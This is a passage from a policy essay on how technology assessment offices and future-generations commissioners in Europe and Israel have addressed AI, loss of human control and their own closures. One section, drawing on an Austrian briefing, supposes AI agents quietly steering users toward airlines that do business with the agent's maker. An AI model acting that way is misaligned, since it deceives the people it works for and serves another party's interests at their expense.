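Klüver and colleagues conclude mainly that offices can work together across borders and that this makes each national study more useful. These findings concern feasibility and come from people who took part. EPTA membership is a rougher test of what became of the seven places PACITA set out to help. In May 2026, EPTA listed none of them among its 14 full members. Lithuania, Portugal and Wallonia had associate members, and the other four were not listed. PACITA trained people and built contacts, but it did not lead to many new offices in the parliaments of those places.

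### How Denmark and Flanders lost their offices

PACITA's coordinator, the Danish Board of Technology, lost its legal basis while the project was under way. The board began as a statutory body in 1986, and a 1995 Act made it independent. The government withdrew its grant to save money, and the Act was no longer in force by 2012. EPTA's *Denmark* records that the board carried on as a private foundation. It merged with another organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It still specialises in public participation and often works with Danish members of parliament, but since 2017 it has been only an associate member of EPTA.

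The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, closed its Institute for Society and Technology (IST) in 2013. According to *Breaking the myth of neutrality* (Delvenne and Parotte, 2018), the 2009 election moved the parliament to the right. The new majority already planned cuts, and the economic crisis gave it another reason to make them. It discussed the future of four parliamentary institutes but abolished only IST. Some politicians still associated the institute with the socialists and greens, who had been its main advocates and had since lost influence. Every party except the greens approved the decision in 2012, and the closure attracted no press coverage.

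Neither body seems to have closed because of bad work. Delvenne and Parotte report that researchers mostly attribute both closures to power politics and find little criticism of the quality of the studies. Hennen and Nierling are cautious about looking for one general cause, but they note that such offices must keep proving their usefulness to changing groups of politicians and defend themselves against the suspicion that they want to hold technology back.

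### Should an assessment office admit to having politics?

Delvenne and Parotte draw the bolder conclusion from these closures that technology assessment offices should give up their usual claim to be neutral. Their university research centre is Wallonia's associate member of EPTA, so they are criticising a community they belong to.

They also argue that an office that organises citizen panels takes the political position that citizens should have more say over technology. PACITA's report on ageing called on governments to ensure "basic care for everyone", which not every party would support. Delvenne and Parotte concede that right-wing parties may have a point when they say these offices sometimes lean left.

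Delvenne and Parotte also argue that neutrality protects an office poorly. Republicans accused OTA of bias despite its balanced board, and no party feels bound to rescue a neutral office. They therefore want each office to state its values and the future it hopes for, and to identify its political allies and adversaries. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is a permanent and healthy part of democracy as long as opponents treat each other as legitimate. On this view, an office should strengthen its allies and weaken its adversaries.

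Practitioners have a good case for neutrality, and much of it follows from how their offices work. Hennen and Nierling point out that a parliament is a client made up of groups with opposing interests. TAB looks for agreement among the party groups before it starts a study, so it could hardly keep working for them after naming one of them an adversary. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut credited the Dutch institute with gaining political influence by acting as a neutral expert.

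The Flemish case also fits the argument less well than Delvenne and Parotte suggest. IST had political allies, but the socialists among them voted to close it. Its association with particular parties became a liability when those parties lost influence. Delvenne and Parotte look mainly at offices that closed, and acknowledge in a note that someone could equally ask whether neutrality helped others to survive. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands have kept their offices through several changes of government.

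Still, they are right that choosing a question and a method involves values, and an office can acknowledge this without siding with a political party. The Rathenau Institute does roughly this. It says it is committed to public values and public participation, and it makes recommendations, which OTA avoided. An overseer of human agency would need to be equally open, because it would inevitably have a view on whether people should keep control of their institutions.

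### The network in 2026

EPTA, founded in 1990, is a loose network of these offices. Its council consists of members of parliament and representatives of the offices' advisory boards, and its presidency passes to a different member each year. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, serve a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. Associates take part in everything but cannot vote on the council. Three or more members can start a joint project if they leave it open to the others, so the network could compare delegation to AI across countries without a new treaty or law. But it has no power over its members, and each member's board would first examine the proposal.

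The network has grown since 2015, when Hennen and Nierling counted 13 members and three associates. Much of the growth has come from associates, several of them outside Europe, such as those in Chile, Japan and South Korea. More recently the total has fallen, from 25 in June 2025, according to TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France* (2025), to 24 in May 2026 and 23 in November, according to EPTA.

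The list of full members is more encouraging, as it includes Spain and Luxembourg, which are not on the older list in EPTA's rules. In Spain, politicians and academics had discussed creating an office for many years without doing so. Luxembourg will hold the network's presidency in 2027.

Funding matters more to an office than membership. The Rathenau Institute's basic grant rose every year from 2021 to 2025, by 28% in total, although inflation offset most of the increase. But according to the institute, Dutch government spending on research and development is planned to fall from €9.7 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2029.

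## What have these bodies said and done about AI so far?

Technology assessment offices have published a good deal about AI, and the Welsh commissioner and Finland's committee have both addressed it. Most of this work covers one harm or one sector at a time, such as faked videos in elections, biased personnel software or chatbots that make things up. Much less of it examines who still makes the decisions, which an overseer of human agency would need to know. A six-page briefing for the Austrian parliament comes close to examining this, but its recommendations cover other matters.

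### Nineteen offices on AI and democracy

For EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), 19 members of the network each wrote a chapter on their own country or region. Norway's technology assessment office coordinated the work, and a team of three summarised the chapters for policymakers. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether anyone had used AI in political campaigns, whether this had caused controversy, and what the government or parliament had done about it. Answers to questions like these provide examples but can't show whether a problem is growing.

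Many of the examples are single incidents. The Danish People's Party posted a fake video in which the prime minister announced the end of Christmas and Easter as public holidays. Austria's employment service launched a chatbot that gave young adults gendered career advice. EPTA's members had seen no lasting effect on any election, though they warned that AI-made content in closed chat groups is hard to detect.

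EPTA's summary discusses delegation mainly under public services. In France, a language model summarises amendments to bills, comments on them and assigns them to the right committee and ministry. This used to take one person between six and ten hours and now takes 15 minutes. Someone who spends a day on amendments also learns what members of parliament want. EPTA's summary counts the time saved but does not discuss whether anyone in the French administration still learns this.

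Most EPTA countries had guidelines for AI in parliament and government, all of which encouraged human oversight. Luxembourg's parliament went further and adopted a charter under which replacing human workers should never be the main purpose of using AI. In 2024, automating actual decisions was "still mostly off the table", and EPTA advised caution about it. The summary includes no way to check whether the people who oversee an AI system ever overrule it.

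### Control by whom?

EPTA's summary discusses democratic control mostly in terms of countries. A few companies, most of them American, have the skills, data and computing power to build AI models, and they decide how fast the models spread. Governments have responded with national supercomputers, language models trained on their own languages, and new ministers and agencies.

This is relevant to human agency because a government that depends on a foreign supplier may find it harder to take back decisions it has delegated to AI. But a ministry can hand its caseworkers' decisions to a domestic model as easily as to an American one, and claimants would notice no difference.

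Some of the new agencies also track how much AI the whole public sector uses, which an overseer would badly need to know. But the same agencies must make AI easy for public bodies to obtain, so they have little reason to record what people lose when they use it.

The Rathenau Institute addressed the question of control more directly some years earlier. In *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values* (2019), it treated AI systems as automated decision systems and asked who has the knowledge needed to make decisions and who determines who has it. Its 2025 work on large technology companies is likewise concerned not only with software errors but also with how much say teachers and civil servants have over their own work.

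### How a human signature loses its value

The Austrian briefing, ÖAW-ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), reviews existing research on AI and the labour market and contains no new data. The technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences wrote it with colleagues in Karlsruhe. The briefing's summary also appears in the monitoring report by Fischer and colleagues.

ÖAW-ITA is cautious about predicting how much unemployment AI will cause. Studies based on what a technology could do tend to underestimate how hard it is to introduce, and standard job descriptions leave out much of what people do at work. Independent researchers have only limited access to models still in development, so the companies that build them shape much of the debate. The institute nevertheless expects job losses in the near future, and early evidence suggests that beginners will find it harder to start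 a career.

Its argument about human control would hold even if nobody lost a job. AI takes over mainly routine tasks, so employees are left with a larger share of difficult ones and also have to monitor and correct the software. Checking an AI system takes judgment and experience, which people usually build through easier work. But employers may use AI to cut entry-level posts, and beginners who find one may let the AI do the tasks they would have learned from. Experienced staff can also lose skills if they trust the system too much. ÖAW-ITA concludes that lost skills, combined with a workload that leaves no time for thorough checks, can systematically undermine the final human decision as a safeguard.

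In the invented benefits office, caseworkers approve the software's recommendations because they lack time. Ten years later, their successors may approve them because they have never decided a claim on their own. If the ministry then cancelled the software contract, it could have nobody able to do the work, even though a rule had required a human signature the whole time.

Each step has some support, but some steps have more than others. For the loss of skills, ÖAW-ITA cites an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI, a very different task from deciding benefit claims. It cites no case in which researchers observed the whole process in one workplace. To test the argument, an office could follow the staff of a few ministries for several years and occasionally ask them to decide cases without the software.

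ÖAW-ITA proposes a different study, on how training, redistribution, the welfare state, working hours and public employment could together soften the effect of AI on jobs. The proposal does not cover the final human decision. One measure the institute discusses, a larger welfare state, would also make people more dependent on the state, a drawback that Kulveit and colleagues described. The institute warns in its briefing that AI may weaken workers' bargaining power but does not consider the political consequences.

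### Agents and the people they work for

AI agents carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or filling in a form, instead of only explaining how to do them. They make delegation much easier, and several offices have taken an interest in them. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), an earlier briefing for the Austrian parliament, raises familiar problems. An agent may make errors, expose private data, or sign a contract that its user did not intend and that someone must pay for.

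It also raises the question of whether agents are loyal to their users. A user who asks an agent for the cheapest flight cannot easily tell whether it has picked an airline that does business with the agent's maker. The user still gives the order, but a company may be steering the choice. A ministry that asks an agent to compare suppliers or draft guidance would be in the same position, with more at stake.

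ÖAW-ITA thought that agents in general would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. But the Digital Markets Act covers "virtual assistants", so regulators could impose special duties on a provider with enough market power. Those duties would deal with the airline better than with the ministry, because the law is about competition.

The briefing's question about loyalty is still current, although its doubts about whether generative AI could reason logically were out of date within about a year. The briefing recommended continuous monitoring of AI agents, starting with a short study to define what to monitor. This monitoring was meant to cover technical and legal developments, but it could also record which decisions people had stopped making.

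Germany's TAB has mostly studied AI sector by sector. The activity report that TAB (2026) published in May includes a profile of agents that operate software, alongside profiles of AI in football, the creative industries and the treatment of rare cancers. These profiles run to about ten pages and are meant to alert members of parliament early. TAB has also completed studies of deepfakes and of software that analyses data about public employees. In the second, it called for transparent criteria, ethical limits and early involvement of staff councils. Staff councils give employees a say in how their employer uses such software, so TAB was protecting a form of human influence, though only in the workplace.

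The Bundestag's research committee approved TAB's next programme on 24 June 2026, choosing from about 50 proposals by party groups and committees. According to TAB, the programme includes the potential and risks of AI agents, and "Law as Code", the idea of writing laws in a form that software can process. TAB will carry out the new studies one after another until the end of 2027, so its findings on agents may come more than two years after the Austrian briefing.

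"Law as Code" may be the more important subject for human agency. An official who applies a rule has to interpret it, and occasionally notices that it makes no sense in a particular person's case. Software that applies the rule directly removes this human judgment. It is not yet known whether TAB will look at this or concentrate on faster and clearer law-making.

German members of parliament have described the problem well without TAB's help. In a question printed by the Bundestag, they accept that agents could make public administration faster and more consistent, but they see new risks to the rule of law where a system does more than assist officials, for instance by prioritizing cases, making preliminary legal assessments or drafting the decision. This is close to what happened in the invented benefits office. The question shows that politicians can ask about delegation before anyone has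 been wronged.

It is less clear whether other recent work addresses the erosion of human agency. EPTA lists a new Dutch project called "Does convenience serve people?" Convenience is a common reason for delegating, so the project could take the Rathenau Institute further into this subject than most offices have gone. The American entry on the same list is about medical wearables in clinical decisions. The European Parliament's technology panel, STOA, covered mental privacy in 2024, alongside textiles, alternative proteins and fishing technologies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025).

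### What citizens worry about

The fullest treatment of the cultural side of gradual disempowerment comes from members of the Dutch public. For *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* ("How many pixels is a hug?", 2026), the Rathenau Instituut asked people how digital technology should affect their relationships. It held two day-long panels, in Groningen and Rotterdam, each with 48 people at tables of eight, and 14 shorter sessions with about 130 people, including secondary school pupils and people with mild intellectual disabilities, who find it harder to join a panel. The interior ministry had asked for the programme.

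Participants were open to technology that helps people stay in touch. They accepted chatbots as therapists only if the treatment was temporary, professionally supervised and based on proven methods. Artificial friends and partners made many of them uneasy or indignant. They feared that people would come to depend on a companion that never argues, and lose the ability to deal with disagreement, grief and other people's needs. They also worried that this could happen unnoticed.

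This worry concerns slow erosion, and it differs from the usual complaints about AI because the user may be content. In response, the Rathenau Instituut calls for stronger rules and supervision for digital systems, limits on making money from intimate relationships, and help for citizens in dealing with the technology and with the loneliness that makes it attractive. It also observes that politicians have so far paid little attention to systems that simulate or replace human contact.

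The dialogues are evidence of what people value, but they can't establish whether users of such companions lose social skills. The institute deliberately asked participants to consider scenarios that don't exist yet. Measuring any loss would require a different study that tested the same people repeatedly over years.

Finland held a much larger discussion about AI in public services in September 2025. Sitra, the country's public innovation fund, ran it with a consultancy on an online platform, separately from the Committee for the Future. The 6,429 participants voted on 194 statements, most of them written by other participants. They were not a representative sample, and more than a thousand of them voted only once.

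The results were still lopsided. Of those who voted on the statement that they did not need to know whether a person or a machine had made a decision about them, 88% disagreed. Large majorities of both enthusiasts and sceptics wanted a human to review the use of AI in decisions and take responsibility for it. And 92% disagreed that political decision-makers know enough about AI.

The experiment also produced a rulebook, based on citizens' views, to help public authorities develop and govern AI systems. Most participants would welcome a rule that a human must take the final decision, but the benefits office already complies with that rule as long as its caseworkers sign the awards. If ÖAW-ITA is right about skills and workload, the safeguard the public is asking for can remain formally in force after it has stopped working.

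Participants wanted a broader discussion and proposed many statements about AI's effects on society and democracy. Of the published statements, 41 dealt with these effects, but Sitra reports that moderators removed many others to keep the discussion on public services. That was sensible for a consultation with a narrow purpose, but it limited discussion of the wider effects.

### AI in Wales and Finland

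Cymru Can, the Welsh commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030, covers AI. Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a short summary of that part of the strategy, says AI could improve health care, transport and education, and that Wales should adopt it in a way that supports human rights, well-being and fairness. It names shortages of skills, infrastructure and data as problems. Almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills, the highest share of any UK region. People over 75 are the most excluded, while women and younger people face more risk from automation.

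These are questions about who gains from AI and who gets left behind. They deserve a commissioner's attention, but resolving them would not settle who is in control. Even if everyone in Wales had fair access to AI and the skills to use it, public bodies could still delegate one decision after another to AI systems until residents had nobody to argue with.

In its 2026 briefing on the Act for the new government, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales mentions AI once, in brackets alongside food, as a focus of its work on the economy. The office writes more about people's influence in general, warning that trust in public institutions is declining and that public bodies do not involve people in decisions as consistently as they should. It also notes that the government's 2025 *Well-being of Wales* report recorded a fall in community cohesion and participation. The office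 does not connect these findings to AI, and there may be no connection so far. But a commissioner who wanted to watch over human agency could start by checking whether public bodies that delegate more to AI also involve people less.

Finland's Committee for the Future has held hearings on AI, including one at which members questioned a language model. This gave them first-hand experience of the technology, but a model's answers are poor evidence of how much Finnish ministries rely on such systems. To learn that, the committee would have to question the ministries. The committee's technology rankings are more relevant to human agency, but they do not establish whether people would gain or lose control.

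Lithuania's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which has set up a working group on AI. According to EPTA, the group's tasks include finding gaps in existing law and judging which sectors need guidelines. The world summits of such committees in 2023 and 2025 also covered digitalisation and AI. Members can compare experiences there, but a summit cannot require any government to respond.

Some offices now face the question of control in their own use of AI. Finland's committee uses AI for much of its technology assessment, and TAB has tried it for spotting trends. TAB's *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* weighs faster research against a narrower range of perspectives and growing dependence on the companies that supply the technology. TAB's sector studies of AI would easily miss such a danger. TAB has since set up a working group on these tools and published guidelines for using them.

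### Is anyone keeping count?

Finding out whether people are losing influence requires measuring the same things more than once. EPTA's 2024 report could have been a first measurement. If the network had sent out the questionnaire again two years later, it would have learned whether automated decisions were still ruled out and how many parliaments had moved from using AI to transcribe speeches to using it to summarise bills. Instead, its next report covered the energy mix (EPTA, 2025), and its November conference in Athens covered urban mobility (EPTA, 2026). EPTA has good reason to change its theme each year because it serves parliaments on every kind of technology, but this leaves no series of comparable results on AI.

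Austria has come closer to setting up something permanent. In 2024, at the labour ministry's request, researchers drew up a plan for an observatory to study AI in the Austrian labour market. In May 2026 ÖAW-ITA was still saying that the observatory could become an important milestone. Such an observatory could track entry-level jobs and working conditions, which would cover part of the economic side of human influence but little of the political side.

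The concept of gradual disempowerment does not appear in either Austrian briefing or in the Welsh commissioner's briefing on the Act, and EPTA's report on democracy came out before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it. An office could measure the problem without using the name, but none of these four documents contains such a measurement. These bodies publish a great deal, so the idea may well appear elsewhere in their work.

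In Wales, at least, a government has had to reply to one of these bodies about AI. Ministers marked the recommendation for a commission on AI "not applicable", without addressing its substance. Their reply is on the public record, though, and the commissioner has asked for fresh replies, so the new government faces the same recommendation.

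## Why are such bodies so often weak or short-lived?

Most of the bodies described so far can advise a government but cannot make it act. The commissioners for future generations in Israel and Hungary had stronger powers. Israel left its post empty after one term, and Hungary turned its commissioner into a deputy ombudsman after about four years. Israel's parliamentary record suggests that many writers are only partly right to conclude that politicians abolish powerful bodies and tolerate weak ones.

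### What Israel's commissioner could demand and delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the post of Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. The bill's main sponsor was Yosef Lapid. According to its explanatory notes, politicians sometimes solve their voters' current problems and leave the consequences to a later government. The notes listed genetic engineering and other new technologies as possible dangers, and gave the Millennium Bug, a date fault in older computers, as an example of a problem that forethought might have prevented.

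The Knesset Commission for Future Generations reproduced the law in a paper on its work. The World Future Council, an advocacy organisation, put the paper online in 2016. The commissioner worked inside parliament. A panel of three Knesset members and three academics drew up a shortlist, and the Speaker chose from it with the approval of the House Committee, which deals with the Knesset's own affairs. The Speaker could renew the commissioner's five-year term. The remit covered 12 fields, including technology, health, education and the economy.

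Officials had to send the commissioner every bill. If he declared that one had particular relevance for future generations, the chair of the committee handling it had to invite him to the debate, agree the timing with him, and give him a reasonable period to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of that opinion then went to the full Knesset with the bill. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes this ability to delay bills as perhaps his most significant power. The law set no maximum for a "reasonable" period, and a government that needs a budget passed by a certain date can't wait long.

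He could also demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, could inspect. This covered ministries, local authorities and state-owned companies, though a minister could withhold papers to protect security, foreign relations or public safety. In the hypothetical benefits office, such a commissioner could have asked the ministry how often its caseworkers overruled the software. He would have had no similar right to information from an ordinary private supplier.

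Later accounts often credit the commissioner with a veto. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024; first published in 2018) lists powers to veto and initiate legislation. The law gave him neither power. He could recommend a bill, but a member of parliament or the government had to introduce it. He could hold up a debate but not a final vote. At most, a well-timed delay could have the effect of a veto.

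### Shoham's five years

The only person to hold the post was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge who had been legal adviser to the committee that prepared Lapid's bill. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000), the minutes of one of that committee's meetings on the bill, lists only two members as present, the chair and Lapid. So the post began with a fairly small circle of people who had worked on it closely.

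Shoham later told the House Committee that his office had dealt with 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills, and had written 145 opinions and position papers. He usually accepted a bill's purpose and asked for changes, and he did much of this behind the scenes. If a committee agreed to his changes, he did not have to submit a formal opinion, so both sides had a reason to settle early. The counts of matters and opinions don't show how many laws turned out differently because of the office.

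Some of his work, such as supporting a national council for civil research, was uncontroversial, but other parts were bound to make enemies. He backed a higher retirement age, asked for a multi-year state budget, and wanted the government to consider the future when it brought in the Arrangements Law, a package of economic measures that accompanies the budget. He also fought to have the assets of Israel Railways used to develop the railway, in a dispute he valued at 45 billion shekels. By his own account, these positions often clashed with those of the governing coalition's chair.

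### How the Israeli post ended

Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006), the minutes of the House Committee for 30 October, describes him as the former commissioner, on leave before retirement. Averchenkova and colleagues date the closure to 2005, which those minutes rule out. Jones and colleagues write that the commission had only a five-year mandate, but five years was the length of one commissioner's term. The post had no end date, and the law provided for a successor.

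At that October meeting Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, asked the committee to speed up a bill abolishing the post. He said he agreed with the principle but the results did not justify the cost, which he put at 5 million shekels a year. Shoham replied that the figure was 2.3 million, for six jobs including his own. Yitzhaki wanted to act quickly while the post was vacant, because a new commissioner would have a term fixed by law, which would make the arrangement hard to change. He promised that a better arrangement would follow quickly.

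Four years later the Knesset had neither appointed a commissioner nor created a replacement. The post still existed in law, and in November 2010 the House Committee discussed another bill to remove it. The minutes of that debate, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), are the best available evidence of politicians' objections to the office. Yariv Levin of Likud, one of the bill's two sponsors, chaired the meeting.

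His co-sponsor, the ultra-Orthodox member Moshe Gafni, complained that legislators already had legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court watching over them. He also disliked the title of commissioner, which reminded him of British rule, and argued that the Knesset's research centre had grown enough to do the commissioner's work. Rachel Adatto, from the opposition party Kadima, supported abolition because she thought members now took the environment seriously without a commissioner.

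Levin objected more fundamentally to an official giving a view on what the Knesset should do. He agreed that legislators needed to know a bill's long-term effects, and he was happy to get that information from researchers. But he said he could argue as an equal only with another member, not with the Oracle of Delphi. If he disagreed with the commissioner, he said, he would start the public argument at a disadvantage, even though each had an agenda and the only difference was that voters had elected Levin to represent his.

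Shoham offered to give up the clause on delay and asked whether it would help to call the post an adviser. Levin said the name was not the problem. So by 2010, removing the strongest formal power was not enough to win over the bill's sponsor, because he objected to an unelected official with public standing taking any position at all. The delays may have mattered more while they were still happening. Jones and colleagues quote a 2013 paper from the Knesset's research centre, according to which members had felt the commission "received too much authority to interfere in their work" and had worried about its cost.

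Some supporters took Levin's point seriously. The Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים* (2023), a private member's bill to protect the rights of future generations, would set up a council whose head could describe the range of a decision's consequences but could not support or oppose it. This would make the post easier for politicians to accept, but it would also stop the head from telling a minister that a plan was a mistake.

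### Hungary's commissioner and his demotion

Hungary's first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations took office in 2008. Shoham said the Hungarians had drawn on Israel's experience. Parliament elected the commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or nature protection and could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. The commissioner's job was to protect the right to a healthy environment, which the constitution then guaranteed.

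The commissioner mainly investigated complaints. Jones and colleagues count over 200 substantive cases a year, many of which led to successful legal action. He also gave opinions on environmental legislation and researched long-term development. He could call for an end to environmentally damaging activity, and the police and other authorities could back him up, so he could intervene directly against private interests, unlike the Israeli and Welsh commissioners.

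The drawback was that the office dealt only with the environment and spent much of its effort on individual complaints. Relying on complaints works when residents can see or smell a problem, but it would work poorly for the hypothetical benefits office, where few claimants complain.

Accounts of when the office ended differ by a year because parliament passed the new ombudsman law in 2011 and it took effect at the start of 2012. The law merged Hungary's four commissioners into a single ombudsman's office and gave responsibility for future generations to a deputy. The deputy can monitor developments, warn the public and the authorities, and take part in the ombudsman's inquiries, but must ask the ombudsman to open an inquiry or take a case to the Constitutional Court. The budget also fell sharply.

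The right-wing Fidesz party had recently come to power and was writing a new constitution. Jones and colleagues think the commissioner's interventions against business and government had probably created pressure to weaken him. That is plausible, but the reform also abolished commissioners who worked on other subjects, so it cannot have been only a response to him. A government that wanted fewer independent watchdogs would probably have weakened his office even if he had been less active.

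### Four comparative studies

Jones and colleagues, who were among the first to look for a pattern, compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, using published documents and earlier research. They judged success by whether an institution affected decisions, whether it increased public discussion of future generations, and how long it lasted. They concluded that politicians tend to reject institutions that get too much power too early, while institutions with little power cannot protect future generations. For the British Parliament, they recommended starting with an institution that had no substantive powers, because they thought a small step was better than none.

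Their conclusion about power rests on two cases, Israel and Hungary. The bodies that survived are also not a fair comparison. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a research unit in the prime minister's office, has never had to deal with a hostile new government, because one party has run the country for more than half a century. The Welsh commissioner had only just started work when they wrote.

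In a 2023 cross-country comparison, Moritz von Knebel rated institutions on qualities such as power, impartiality and longevity, and placed the Welsh commissioner first. He also stressed that an institution needs enough power to change something but loses legitimacy if it seems to override elected politicians. The Welsh commissioner's right to a public reply falls between too little power and too much. But a rating that rewards longevity will favour bodies that politicians find easy to tolerate, so the commissioner's high score is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

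Michael Rose's 2024 review of institutions with a direct mandate to represent future generations is more useful for explaining why these bodies are weak. As Averchenkova and colleagues summarise it, almost all of them can only consult, recommend, review and reach out to the public. The Welsh commissioner was the only one still operating with any hard power, so Rose did not count the Hungarian deputy's powers as hard.

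Rose also found that many of these institutions take part in policymaking at the beginning, when governments decide which problems to address, and at the end, when officials carry out and evaluate a policy. Few are involved in between, when ministries draft a proposal and parliament adopts it. A body left out of this middle stage can warn about automation in general and later criticise a particular system, but it has no part in the discussion where a minister decides to buy that system. Shoham, by contrast, joined committee debates while members could still change a bill, and many of them resented this.

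For a 2026 study, Averchenkova and Machani interviewed seven practitioners, researchers and advocates from several regions between March and April. Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker about failures, but most people who work in this field want such institutions to exist. They mentioned support from several parties most consistently as a protection, and also valued independence and a firm legal basis.

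A legal basis may protect these bodies less than hoped. Israel's commissioner had one, but the Knesset left the post empty. Gafni argued for repeal because the vacancy put parliament in breach of its own law. The US Congress closed OTA by cutting its funding and never repealed the act that created it. A statute can stop a minister from closing a body overnight, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will appoint its head or pay its staff.

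### Why politicians let these bodies go

The simplest explanation is that people who don't exist yet cannot vote. Naor Yerushalmi, who led an umbrella group of Israeli environmental organisations, told the House Committee that future generations have no lobbyist. His group and the national students' union were campaigning to keep the commissioner's post, which had by then been vacant for four years. A 2024 survey in six countries, cited by Averchenkova and colleagues, found over 75% support for institutions of this kind, but few voters are likely to change their vote over one.

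Unborn people's inability to vote helps explain why all such bodies are vulnerable, but not why some survive. It applies equally in Finland and Israel, yet Finland's committee has lasted since 1993 while Israel's commission did not survive.

The same is true of the delay before any benefits appear. One of the 2026 interviewees said the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight years to become measurable. Shoham had five years and the Hungarian commissioner had about four. When Yitzhaki questioned the value of the Israeli office, he could point to its cost in the next year's budget. Shoham could only reply that the country would have avoided some large failures if people had listened to him, a claim that was impossible to prove and unlikely to persuade those who had ignored him.

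Money explains why these bodies are weak better than it explains why they are closed. Even on Yitzhaki's figure, the Israeli office was far too small for its abolition to noticeably reduce public spending, so its cost was more convincing as a public justification than as a motive. But politicians who control a body's small budget can weaken it without abolishing it. Hungary cut its commissioner's budget along with his powers, and the Welsh commissioner can no longer save up for his most expensive reviews.

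Dependence on a few individuals fits the Israeli case well. The office had one main sponsor and one office-holder, and its opponents acted when the office-holder's term ended. Nitzan Horowitz, a member who wanted to keep the post, alluded to personal motives behind the earlier bill, so personal hostility may have played some part. Hostility was not the whole explanation, because Gafni praised Shoham as a serious and talented man while arguing for abolition. But in Hungary, the commissioner lost his office even though a wide range of parties and civil society groups had supported its creation.

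A change of government comes closest to a common factor. Shoham said the attempt to get rid of his office began when Israel got a new prime minister and a new Speaker. Hungary's reform followed Fidesz's election victory, and OTA and the Flemish institute closed after elections changed the majority. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which advised the government and often disagreed with it, lost its role in 2010, the year a new coalition took office.

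France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland have all changed governments several times without closing their bodies. A new majority can close one, and is more likely to do so if the body seems to belong to the previous majority or has few users in the new one. Finland's committee has members from across parliament, so an incoming government usually includes people who have sat on it. The coalition of 2006 had nobody with a similar connection to Shoham's office. By 2010 members of opposing parties agreed that the office should be abolished, so parties can also unite against a body that none of them finds useful.

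### Does power itself provoke abolition?

The figures offer some support for the idea that hard powers make a body more vulnerable. According to these studies, three commissioners have had such powers, in Israel, Hungary and Wales, and two of them lost those powers within about five years. Most of the advisory bodies still exist. Two losses out of three would be rather unlikely if power made no difference, but with so few cases it could well be chance.

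Bodies with little power can still be abolished. OTA never used its power to subpoena witnesses, and Congress could ignore everything it wrote. The Danish and Flemish technology assessment bodies and the British commission could only advise. The British case is especially awkward for Jones and colleagues' recommendation to begin with soft powers, because they suspect that the commission's criticism of government contributed to its abolition.

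Politicians seem to resent interference, and a body can interfere without any legal power. A well-argued public report can embarrass a minister as much as a delayed debate. Levin understood this when he said that he was free to reject the commissioner's advice but would suffer for it in the public argument. If an overseer reported that claimants could no longer reach a human decision-maker, it would be criticising a project that had saved the minister money. The minister might want to get rid of the overseer even if it could not compel a reply.

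This weakens the case for denying a new body hard powers so that it will survive. A modest hard power probably adds some risk, but much of the risk comes from doing the job properly. A body that avoided that risk by never criticising anyone would have little reason to exist.

### Who may speak for people who do not exist?

Some of the resistance is self-interested, but some is principled. Unlike a commissioner for children, a commissioner for future generations cannot ask the people he represents what they want. People born in 2090 will surely disagree with one another as people do now, and today's decisions affect how many of them there will be, who they are and what they value. They cannot show that the commissioner is wrong about them, and they cannot dismiss him. The worry is common enough that Engelbrecht and Kuslits (2023) give a chapter of *Institutions for Future Generations* to whether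 such representation amounts to "dictatorship in the name of the future".

Shoham answered that he only made recommendations, which members could reject, and that nobody had ever used his opinions to challenge the Knesset in the Supreme Court. He was also accountable in some ways, since the Knesset had to debate his annual report and the Speaker could remove him for misconduct with the House Committee's agreement. But this made him answerable to present-day politicians, whose short-termism he was supposed to correct. Horowitz suggested letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner, which would have made the post more accountable but much less independent.

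Graham Smith, a political scientist who supports offices for future generations, accepts that they have a legitimacy problem. He observed in 2019 that institutions meant to challenge short-termism "themselves become victims of short-term politics". He proposes making public participation a regular part of their work, especially through deliberative mini-publics. These are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to reflect the wider population, who question experts and agree on recommendations, as the panels at Denmark's consensus conferences did. A commissioner who took a mini-public's conclusions to parliament would be presenting the considered judgment of a cross-section of citizens, and Levin could no longer call them one appointed person's agenda.

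Some evidence suggests that citizens can take a longer view. Averchenkova and colleagues cite experiments by Keishiro Hara and others in which people deliberated as if they belonged to an imagined future generation. They became more likely to support long-term and far-reaching policies. But the participants may partly have been playing the role the organisers gave them, and living people cannot consent on behalf of others by imagining their lives.

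Smith's proposal is more cautious than one by the philosopher Rupert Read, who wanted to let randomly chosen citizens veto laws that threaten future people's basic needs. Jones and colleagues rejected Read's idea because bodies with vetoes had not lasted. A mini-public that only advises avoids the most serious democratic objection because elected politicians still make the decision.

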